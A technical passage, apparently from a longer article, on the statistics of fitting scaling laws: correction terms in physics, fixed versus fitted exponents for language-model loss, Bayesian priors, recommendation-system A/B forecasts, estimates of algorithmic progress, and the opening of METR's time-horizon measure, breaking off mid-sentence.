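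The quality of the fit did not reveal the problem. Noise alone would produce a worse fit than the one-correction fit 64% of the time at q = 3.5 and 69% of the time at q = 3, even though the fitted exponent at q = 3 is ten standard errors from the exact value.

Adding the second correction does not reliably solve the problem. At q = 3.25, the estimate comes within one standard error of the exact value, but mainly because the standard error grows sixfold. At q = 3.75, the two corrections should be easier to separate because their exponents differ more, but the estimate overshoots the exact value by two standard errors. Garoni and colleagues conclude that the accurate result at q = 3.5 was probably a fluke.

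Another remedy is to drop the smallest systems, where the neglected corrections are largest. Garoni and colleagues raise the minimum size until the fit is acceptable and dropping more sizes no longer improves it much. But the one-correction fit at q = 3.5 already leaves out lattices below 64 and is still biased. Dropping sizes also narrows the range available for separating the terms.

Theory can also fix every exponent and leave only the coefficients to fit. Caselle and Hasenbusch did this in *Critical amplitudes and mass spectrum of the 2D Ising model*, which studies a simple model of a magnet in an external field. Theory predicts that correlations between distant spins contain several decaying exponentials. Earlier simulations had found evidence of only the slowest one, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting sums of exponentials, the ill-posed problem described in the first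 section. They instead calculated the decay rates directly, then fitted how the rates vary with the field, using seven or eight terms with exponents from theory. They found excellent agreement with the predictions. They estimated the error from leaving out further terms by varying the number of terms and data points.

A third option is to change the system so that a correction disappears. Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, studied a three-dimensional model of the type of transition that physicists expect in superfluid helium. At the critical point, certain ratios measured on a lattice of side L follow

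R(L) = R* + b·L^(−0.789) + c·L^(−2.025) + …

Here b and c depend on the ratio of two couplings between spins. Hasenbusch tuned this ratio until b was zero. Theory predicts that the leading correction then vanishes from every other quantity too. Near the same ratio, c also happens to be small. The resulting estimate of one critical exponent is 1.48872 ± 0.00005. The conformal bootstrap, an independent theoretical method, gives 1.4886 ± 0.0002.

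Developers of language models can drop their smallest runs from a fit and shrink the data term by training on far more text than usual. But they have no setting that removes the floor and no exact theory to check their exponents against.

### Exponents of 1/3 and 1 for language models

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, Liu and Gore argue that theory can already fix the exponents of language models. They propose

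L = L₀ + c_D·D^(−1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where m is the width of the network (the length of the vector that represents each token) and ℓ is its number of layers. Only the floor L₀ and the three coefficients depend on the data and the design. This is a much stronger constraint than sharing unknown exponents between optimizers. Each exponent has its own mechanism:

- The 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the predictions become concentrated on a few tokens, softmax makes the gradients shrink, and the loss falls as the −1/3 power of training time. Time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If each step uses new text, it is roughly proportional to D.
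- The exponent for width comes from superposition. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the resulting error falls as 1/m.
- The exponent for depth comes from averaging. Many layers make similar, small updates, and their errors partly cancel, as in an average of ℓ independent measurements, whose squared error falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead approximated one smooth process step by step, the exponent would be 3.

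A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12·m²·ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). At that ratio, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). This exponent equals the data exponent, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget.

Liu and Gore fixed the data exponent at 1/3 and fitted the law to the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, leaving out the ten with the least data. They found a floor of 1.785 ± 0.006 and a data coefficient c_D of 1084 ± 11. The uncertainty in c_D is 1%, compared with 62% in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, who also estimated the exponents. Almost all of the improvement comes from fixing the exponent, because raising it by 0.01 would raise c_D by about 26%. The 1% uncertainty is therefore meaningful only if the exponent is exactly 1/3.

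They also refitted the law with free exponents. The table includes a similar check on 324 of the 404 Farseer runs. In those models, width is proportional to depth, so even with fixed exponents, the data determine only one combined size coefficient.

| Runs | Exponent | Predicted | Fitted | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Data | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 2.2 |
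| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Farseer | Data | 1/3 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1.7 |
| Farseer | Size | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 3.3 |

Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the theory. That is a fair description but a weak reason to fix the exponents. The depth estimate agrees with 1 mainly because it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.4. The interval does exclude 3, which is useful evidence for averaging. If the standard errors are right, the width exponent is somewhat below its theoretical value and the Farseer size exponent is clearly below its own. The width and depth exponents, 0.87 and 0.97, imply a size exponent of 0.30 at the best shape, which agrees with the Farseer estimate.

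The choice of runs weakens the check further. Liu and Gore chose how many runs to drop by minimizing the standard errors of the fixed-exponent fit. Dropping undertrained models is reasonable, because the law is supposed to hold only after enough training. But dropping runs that the fixed exponents fit badly also shrinks these standard errors, and the free-exponent check then uses only the runs that remain. On this dataset, leaving out five runs lowered the data exponent from 0.452 to 0.366 in the refits by Besiroglu and colleagues, and Liu and Gore found 0.34 after leaving out ten. The fits differ in other ways too, but the estimate moved towards 1/3 as more runs were left out.

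The exponents can still vary enough to change training advice. With the Farseer estimates of 0.30 and 0.349, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls by about 40% for each thousandfold increase in compute, whereas it stays constant if both exponents are fixed at 1/3.

Even with the exponents fixed, the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on how the law describes size. The ratio equals (c_D/c_N)³, where c_N is the coefficient of the combined size term, so a small percentage error in either coefficient roughly triples in the ratio. The width-and-depth fit to the Chinchilla runs implies 36 tokens per parameter, with a reported uncertainty of 2. Liu and Gore's simpler fit to the same 235 runs, which uses a single size term, implies about 24. Part of the gap exists because the first figure assumes models have the best shape, which the actual models only approximate.

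The case is stronger for training time than for the other exponents. Liu and Gore also fitted training curves from four Pythia models and found time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification. A fairer test would fit the law to small runs twice, once with fixed exponents and once with free ones, and compare how well the two fits predict larger runs.

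### An exponent that depends on the text

A rival theory derives the data exponent from the text itself and gets much lower values. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from how far back a model can usefully look when it predicts the next token.

First, the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance n* at which the two are equal:

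n* = P^(1/(2b))

Second, knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The gap between the remaining uncertainty with n tokens of context and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

Third, suppose the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*. Most of its remaining excess loss then comes from the text it can't yet use, so the excess loss falls as (n*)^(−γ), or P^(−γ/(2b)). The data exponent is therefore γ/(2b), where γ and b are both properties of the text.

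Cagnetta and colleagues measured them for two collections and compared the predictions with the learning curves of small transformers.

| Text | γ | b | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (synthetic children's stories) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The intervals for the predicted and measured exponents overlapped on both collections over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts how the loss depends on context length and data together. Cagnetta and colleagues used γ and b to rescale the curves for different context lengths, and the rescaled curves fell close to a single line. This tests the theory more strictly than matching one slope does, and none of the parameters used came from fitting the learning curves.

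The evidence that the exponent differs between texts is weaker. The two predictions differ by 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.028, so the difference could be due to chance. But both predictions are far below 1/3.

Several things could explain that distance. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponent depends on the text early in training and becomes 1/3 later, once the predictions are sharply concentrated. If so, the effective exponent rises with scale, which the additive law can't reproduce. The theories may also describe different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore's mechanism concerns the number of training steps. Single-pass runs increase both together, so they can't separate the two, as Bryant and Liu's extended law showed.

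Leaving out the floor could also contribute. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ by fitting a power law directly to the measured losses, and their rescaled curves have no floor. Omitting a floor lowers the fitted exponent, as it did in the single-variable fits.

Their experiments cover useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens. Neither theory is well enough established to treat the data exponent of a large model as known.

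### What a prior contributes

A prior allows an analyst to use a theory without treating it as certain. Suppose the runs alone give an estimate m with standard error s, and the prior is a normal distribution with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. If the errors are normal too, the combined (posterior) estimate has

1/s_post² = 1/s² + 1/s₀²

m_post = (1 − w)·m + w·m₀, with w = (1/s₀²) / (1/s² + 1/s₀²)

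Precision is the inverse of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the data precision and the prior precision, and w is the prior's share of that sum. Fixing an exponent is the limit in which the prior width s₀ is zero and w is 1.

With several parameters, the precisions become matrices:

Λ_post = JᵀJ/σ² + Λ₀

where J is the Jacobian, σ the noise in each run and Λ₀ the precision matrix of the prior. The prior's share now depends on the direction in parameter space. In the first section's example with two coefficients, the data determined one combination to about 0.8% and another only to about 9%. A prior with a standard deviation of 2% on each coefficient contributes 14% of the precision for the first combination and 95% for the second. The same modest prior hardly affects what the data already fix and almost entirely decides what they leave open.

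The earlier three-run example, with a true floor of 1.7, a true exponent of 0.34 and independent errors of 0.01, is a simple illustration of the effect on a forecast. Suppose the measured losses equal the true ones. The runs alone then give an exponent of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.041, so their precision is 1/0.041², or about 590. One analyst has a prior of 0.30 ± 0.01 and another has 0.38 ± 0.01. Each prior has a precision of 10,000, which is 94% of the combined precision of 10,590.

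The table shows results from a linear approximation to the law near the best fit. The last two rows use the same prior means with standard deviations ten times as large.

| Prior on the exponent | Prior's share | Posterior exponent | Posterior floor | Forecast at N = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.340 ± 0.041 | 1.700 ± 0.047 | 1.734 ± 0.032 |
| 0.30 ± 0.01 | 94% | 0.302 ± 0.010 | 1.659 ± 0.016 | 1.706 ± 0.013 |
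| 0.38 ± 0.01 | 94% | 0.378 ± 0.010 | 1.741 ± 0.016 | 1.762 ± 0.013 |
| 0.30 ± 0.10 | 15% | 0.334 ± 0.038 | 1.694 ± 0.043 | 1.729 ± 0.030 |
| 0.38 ± 0.10 | 15% | 0.346 ± 0.038 | 1.706 ± 0.043 | 1.738 ± 0.030 |

With the narrow priors, both analysts fit all three runs to within 0.008, less than the noise. Their forecasts differ by 0.056, more than four times the uncertainty either would report, and each is more than two standard deviations from the true value of 1.734. The narrow priors cut the stated uncertainty by more than half while making the forecasts worse. A prior centred on 0.34 would have cut the uncertainty by the same amount and been right, but nothing in these runs could have identified it in advance.

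The wide priors avoid this problem but add little. They reduce the uncertainty of the forecast only from 0.032 to 0.030.

### Forecasts for recommendation systems

A posterior distribution can also give the probability that a proposed change will help. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) use such probabilities to decide which changes to a recommendation model are worth testing at full scale. They train the changed model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, reducing model size and data together. They then fit a scaling law and calculate the probability that the changed model's full-scale loss will be lower than the existing model's known loss. The five small runs together use about 55% as much compute as one full run.

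An appendix extends this method to a law with a floor, f(s) = θ₃ + θ₁·s^(−θ₂), where s is the scale. The logarithms of the floor θ₃, the coefficient θ₁, the exponent θ₂ and the noise level each get a broad normal prior. The posterior no longer has a closed formula, so a sampling program draws many sets of parameters in proportion to their posterior probability. Evaluating the law at full scale for each set gives a distribution of forecasts, and the share of forecasts below the existing model's loss is the probability of an improvement. Sampling also preserves the correlations between the floor and the exponent, which separate error bars would omit.

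The forecasts Chen and colleagues report come from a simpler version, a power law in model size and data with no floor and no informative prior. These forecasts therefore show what happens without a floor but don't test the priors.

The largest test covers 30 changes to HSTU, a model that predicts which film a user will rate next. The rule is to accept a change if the probability that it lowers the loss by more than 1% exceeds 90%. With the five small runs, the rule is right for 27 of the 30 changes. It accepts 10 of the 11 that lowered the loss by more than 1% and wrongly accepts two others. One of these had a stated probability of 91% but raised the loss by 1.0%.

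The decisions are more accurate than the probabilities they are based on. The 30 probabilities sum to 19.5 expected improvements of more than 1%, but only 11 occurred. If the probabilities were correct and the errors independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely.

The missing floor is a plausible cause, because a fit without one predicts too low a loss at full scale. Chen and colleagues compare that prediction with the existing model's measured loss, which doesn't have this bias, so nearly every change would look better than it is. The small-scale fits explain more than 97% of the variance for almost every change, but that doesn't rule out a floor.

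Some of the stated probabilities also change too abruptly. One change to Wukong, a model that predicts clicks on ads, replaces part of the network with an attention layer. The probability that this would lower the loss by at least 0.05% fell from 92% after four small runs to 0.0% after five. At full scale, the change raised the loss by 0.1%. For a change to the learning rate, the probability rose from 0.1% to 99.3%, and the loss fell by 0.10%. Both final forecasts were right, but well-calibrated probabilities should rarely reverse like this. The calculation assumes that the power law holds exactly, and a prior on its parameters would not fix that error.

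### Justified priors and convenient bounds

A prior is easiest to defend if its source is independent of the runs in the fit. The correction exponents in the physics examples come from theories that have passed many other tests. Theory also supports a lower limit of zero for the loss floor, because the unpredictability of text can't be negative. Earlier experiments can justify a prior too, if its width reflects how much the parameter varies between experiments. The size term that Choshen and colleagues borrowed from earlier work suited OLMo but not OPT, so a prior based on OLMo alone would have been much too narrow for OPT.

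Many limits have no such basis. Fitting programs need a search region, and analysts often choose one that is large enough to seem harmless. Such a limit works like a prior that gives equal probability to every value inside the region and none to values outside it. It has no effect if the data keep the estimate well inside the region, but otherwise it determines the estimate, as it did for the coefficient A in the additive fits by Videau and colleagues.

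If the search in the three-run example allows exponents only up to 0.30, the best fit has an exponent of exactly 0.30 and forecasts 1.704. Refits with fresh noise would return the same exponent about five times out of six, so a bootstrap would make it look well determined. Yet moving the limit to 0.32 would move the forecast to 1.719. An analyst can detect this dependence on the limit by widening the limits until the forecast stops changing, and should report the dependence if the forecast keeps changing.

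With a normal prior, the simplest way to check how much the data added is to compare the widths of the prior and the posterior. The prior's share w equals s_post²/s₀², so if the posterior is almost as wide as the prior, the data added very little. The same comparison is useful for the priors in models of AI time horizons. Anyone making this comparison should also test whether the prior and the data conflict, because the formula gives a narrow posterior even when they do. In the three-run example, a prior of 0.18 ± 0.01 would give a posterior of 0.19 ± 0.01, although the prior and the data are almost four standard errors apart.

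Readers with a different prior need to know how it would change the forecast. In the same example, raising the exponent by 0.01 and refitting the other parameters raises the forecast by 0.007. Publishing this sensitivity next to the forecast lets readers substitute another exponent without repeating the fit.

Garoni and colleagues report statistical error separately from error due to the choice of formula. Theory does not supply the exponent that describes how much their simulation slows down on larger lattices, and they estimate it as 0.143 ± 0.003 ± 0.092 at q = 2. The first error is statistical, and the second, about thirty times as large, is their judgment of the formula error, based on the difference between fits with and without a constant term. In the same format, the three-run forecast with the two narrow priors would be 1.734 ± 0.013 ± 0.028, where the second error is half the distance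 between the two analysts' forecasts.

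## Separating training compute from algorithmic progress

The runs in the cases so far mostly came from teams that controlled how they trained their models. Trends in AI capabilities instead come from systems that many developers released over many years. Those developers used more training compute every year and also found better ways to use it. Forecasters want to know how much each contributed to the trends, because compute growth could slow while research continues.

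Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 10^25 operations last year takes 2 × 10^24 this year, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of five.

### Two accounts of one trend

Suppose a capability score S depends on training compute C and on the date t in years:

S = k·log₁₀ C + g·t + constant

Here k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and g is the number of points that better algorithms add each year at fixed compute. If frontier compute grows by a factor of G each year, the frontier score rises by

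k·log₁₀ G + g

points a year. A trend through frontier models determines only this sum. The same thing happens to the size and data terms when every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

In a hypothetical example, the score rises 15 points and compute grows fivefold each year (log₁₀ 5 is 0.70). If k, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, is 10, compute contributes 7 points a year and algorithms contribute 8. If k is 20, compute contributes 14 and algorithms contribute 1. Both accounts fit the trend equally well. But if compute growth slows to twofold a year (log₁₀ 2 is 0.30), the first predicts a rise of about 11 points a year and the second about 7.

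The compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of r = 10^(g/k), which is 6.3 in the first account and 1.12 in the second. Substituting g = k·log₁₀ r into the sum gives the effect of a slowdown from G to G′:

new pace / old pace = (log G′ + log r) / (log G + log r)

The table applies this formula to the same invented trend.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Points per tenfold compute (k) | Points a year from algorithms (g) | Pace after the slowdown |
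|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 21.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 12.6 |

Published estimates of r range from about 3 to 60, but the forecasts in those rows differ by less than 3 points a year. Whether r is 1 or 3 affects the forecasts more. All of these forecasts assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows, which is doubtful.

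### An estimate from language-model losses

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on three standard text collections. They added yearly improvement to both terms of the additive law:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b·t)

The rates a and b measure how fast better algorithms shrink the size term and the data term. The compute needed for a given loss falls at a continuous rate of a/α + b/β per year. The median estimate is that it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and later work usually rounds the factor to 3. The estimate is now historical because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

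The fit needed several constraints. The preferred version has no loss floor and uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all three text collections. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the parameters, pulls weakly determined ones towards zero. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 combinations of formula and penalty by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss.

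Omitting the floor does less harm here than in a loss forecast. In a law with one shrinking term, a missing floor reduces the apparent exponent and the apparent yearly rate by the same factor, R/(R + δ) in the notation of the single-variable fits, so their ratio stays the same. When Ho and colleagues included a floor, the halving time changed only from 8.4 to 8.8 months, but this is a weak test because the fitted floor was close to zero.

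The separate rates are much less certain than their combination. The estimate of a is 0.004 (interval −0.058 to 0.032) and the estimate of b is 0.036 (interval −0.002 to 0.080), so neither differs clearly from zero. In the bootstrap refits, a high value of one comes with a low value of the other. The data therefore show that models became more efficient, but not whether the gain came from better use of parameters or of data.

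Ho and colleagues also fitted a scaling law that depends on total compute alone. Its compute exponent was only 0.004, so the fit attributed nearly all the improvement to algorithms and gave a short halving time of 1 to 5 months. Its error on held-out models was about 15 times that of their preferred version. They rejected it as unrealistic because it treats a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens.

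### An estimate from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces loss with a capability score estimated from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicts a model's result on a benchmark by taking the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplying it by a slope for that benchmark, and applying an S-shaped function.

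This model is structurally non-identifiable because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers removed both freedoms by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also used a mild L2 penalty to discourage large parameter values. The choice of unit hardly matters for algorithmic progress, because it cancels in the ratio g/k.

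They then described each model by S = k·ln C + b, where C is training compute and b is the model's algorithmic quality. To separate k from b, they measured k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed to reach a given S fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

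The range across the three families, including statistical error, is 1 to 50. The table shows how much the answer depends on k. The last two rows come from checks in the appendix. The k in the last row is inferred from that row's other two figures.

| Source of k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
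| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |
| All models, ignoring their dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 (1.1–6.5) |
| All models, regression on compute and date | 0.12 | 0.37 | 20 (7–40) |

Because of the degeneracy, the rows lie close to a straight line, where the yearly rise in b is 0.61 − 1.75k. For every model, b equals S − k·ln C, so its yearly rise must equal the yearly rise in S minus k times the yearly rise in ln C. The coefficient of 1.75 corresponds to compute growth of about sixfold a year.

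The forecasts again differ less than the estimates of algorithmic progress. If compute doubles every year, the LLaMA 2 row, with algorithmic progress of 4 times a year, implies a rise of 0.40 units a year. The LLaMA 3.1 row, with progress of 20 times a year, implies a rise of 0.48.

Ignoring the dates biases k upwards. Later models used both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line to all the models counts gains from algorithms as gains from compute. Including the date removes this bias in principle, but date and compute are correlated, which makes the result unreliable, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

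### Catch-up progress

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper estimates how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. It uses data on models from 2023 to 2025, combining training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI with an index by the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks.

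For each of thirteen score thresholds, the analysis finds every model that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier one, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope corresponds to compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, and the weighted mean to a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title. The final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

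This method has no formal regularization, but some of the author's choices have a similar effect. The author chose the weights subjectively, gave the highest thresholds no weight, and excluded models whose compute estimates were too speculative. The result is sensitive to one threshold, a score of 45, where the compute needed fell by a factor of about 30,000 per year. This is partly because the large model Grok 3 reached that score first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Even without Grok 3, the factor is about 3,000 per year. Leaving out that threshold lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25.

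In the comments on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had inflated the results because both used a lot of compute for their capability. Removing them lowered the weighted mean only to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the results. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its estimates varied widely.

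Their forecasts were closer than one would expect from their argument. Each predicted how much compute would be needed by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model released a year earlier. The author expected about 20 times less, and the critic about 13 times less.

### Differences of definition

Part of the gap between 3, 6 and 60 exists because the studies measure different things.

| Study | Measure of performance | What counts as progress | How it separates compute from algorithms |
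|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | Pre-training, including better data | Common exponents and yearly rates, no floor, L1 penalty |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score | Pre-training and later training, without distilled models | One k for all years and scales, from three families |
| MIRI, 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Everything, including distillation | Fixed score thresholds, chosen weights |

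Developers catching up to the frontier can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up progress could be faster than frontier progress even if both were known perfectly. The catch-up estimate also uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. Reasoning models use more compute when answering, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run the model.

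The term "algorithmic" is too narrow. Better data may account for most of the gains, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could also change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, according to the same overview.

The wide range of 1 to 50 in the Rosetta Stone study comes mostly from degeneracy, since its method requires a value for k. The catch-up method doesn't need k because it compares the compute of models with roughly the same score. Its uncertainty comes from having few models at each threshold and from selecting those that used the least compute. A model whose compute is greatly underestimated therefore sets the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect.

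The Rosetta Stone study also applied a version of the catch-up method to its own data. The estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two methods' central estimates therefore differ by less than a factor of two when both use the same capability scores.

### Models off the frontier trend

The effects of compute and algorithms are easier to separate when the data include models trained with unusually little or much compute for their date. In the illustrative example, a model trained today with the frontier's algorithms but a tenth of its compute would score 10 points below the frontier if k is 10, and 20 points below if k is 20.

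In a regression on log compute and date, a correlation of ρ between the two multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99 this factor is about 50, so the standard errors are about seven times larger than they would be with no correlation. Adding enough small recent models to the data to reduce ρ to 0.7 would lower the factor to about 2.

However, using small models from the same developer can bias the estimate of k. If the developer distilled them from the largest model, they score better than their own compute would explain, which makes k look too small. The Rosetta Stone study excluded known distilled models for this reason, but it is often not public which models were distilled. If all the models in a family train on the same amount of data, only the size term shrinks as the models get larger, so k may be lower than if size and data had grown together. In both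 cases, a low k makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too high.

### Retraining old and new methods

Experiments can break the correlation directly, by training old designs with modern amounts of compute or new designs with small amounts. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared three designs at several scales, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The designs were an LSTM (the standard kind of network before transformers), a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since 2017.

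Most individual improvements to the transformer saved less than half the compute, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The modern and retro transformers had almost the same scaling exponent, so the improvements between them saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, the factor is about 77. The 2024 study had estimated a gain of 7.2 from the transformer, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, using a formula in which the gain hardly changes with scale.

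To explain progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations and included two gains they hadn't measured: a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, taken from other studies, and a factor of 3.7 from the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, calculated from published scaling laws. The total gain was 3,360 times, and the two changes whose benefit depends on scale made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Extrapolating the 2024 study's trend gives a gain of 22,000 times, although its data contain no direct example of a gain that large.

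The figure of 3,360 is a long extrapolation. Training a model with 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 operations, 100,000 times less than the 2023 level. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.100) for the transformer and C^(−0.065) for the LSTM (invented but plausible exponents), the transformer's advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.065/0.100), or C^0.35. Over a 100,000-fold range of compute, the advantage grows by a factor of 56, but by only 32 if the LSTM's loss falls as C^(−0.070) instead.

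Both exponents also depend on the floor, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 1.9. They report that scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total when the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. Poor tuning of the LSTM could matter too, as it could in the optimizer comparisons, because researchers have put much less effort into finding the best way to scale LSTMs.

### Gains that grow with compute

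If the benefit of an invention grows with scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year but no new inventions. Their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

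At the assumed compute growth of 4.1-fold a year, a 63% yearly increase in the advantage over the LSTM means that the advantage grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is compute. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, the advantage would grow by only 27% a year, and a forecaster who treated the 63% as a steady trend would then overestimate the growth.

Suppose the old method gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute and the current method gains 20. If progress is 15 points a year, the old method's slope attributes 7 points to compute and 8 to algorithms, while the current method's slope attributes 14 to compute and 1 to algorithms. Both splits describe the past correctly, but only the current method's slope predicts what happens when compute growth slows, so the right forecast is 7 points a year.

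A separate yearly term is therefore still usable if it comes with a value of k measured on current methods. Observational data alone may not show whether such a term is adequate. In the 2024 study, a version that also let the exponents change over time predicted held-out models as well as the version with constant exponents, which Ho and colleagues preferred partly because the fitted changes were small. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence that the exponent changed with the move from LSTMs to transformers, but they cover only small models and pre-training loss, so they provide little evidence about reasoning or other recent training methods.

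### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Slower compute growth could also lead to fewer discoveries. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that helps mainly at large scale may show little benefit in small experiments. If discoveries slowed, even the yearly term for current methods would fall.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a simple rule with this property. They forecast the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, and assume that its growth is proportional to compute growth:

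future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They estimate the past ratio from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has the most data on both quantities. For future growth, they use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, then assume growth continues at the final year's rate.

Growth here is measured in logarithms. If compute growth slows from fivefold to twofold, the rule lowers the invented trend of 15 points a year to 15 × 0.30/0.70, or about 6.5 points a year. This equals the forecast with no algorithmic progress, and it doesn't depend on k. The rule doesn't require separating compute from algorithms because it assumes that both slow down together. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, its forecast is too low.

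The assumption matters more for distant milestones. At 15 points a year, a score 30 points above today's is two years away. Under the proportional rule it is 4.6 years away, a delay of 2.6 years, and the delay is twice as long for a 60-point gain. If algorithms instead add 8 points a year regardless of compute, the delay for the 30-point milestone is only about nine months. Whitfill and colleagues likewise find that delays are longer for longer time horizons, and longer at 80% reliability than at 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter at any given date, so more of its growth is still to come when the slowdown begins.

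## The trend in AI time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need. Forecasters rely heavily on the measure. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

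METR's trend comes from two successive fits. The first estimates a horizon from each system's successes and failures, and this estimate trades off against the steepness of the fitted curve. The second fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. Here steady exponential growth is the dominant term and curvature is the correction.

### From task results to a horizon

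METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between about a second and 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

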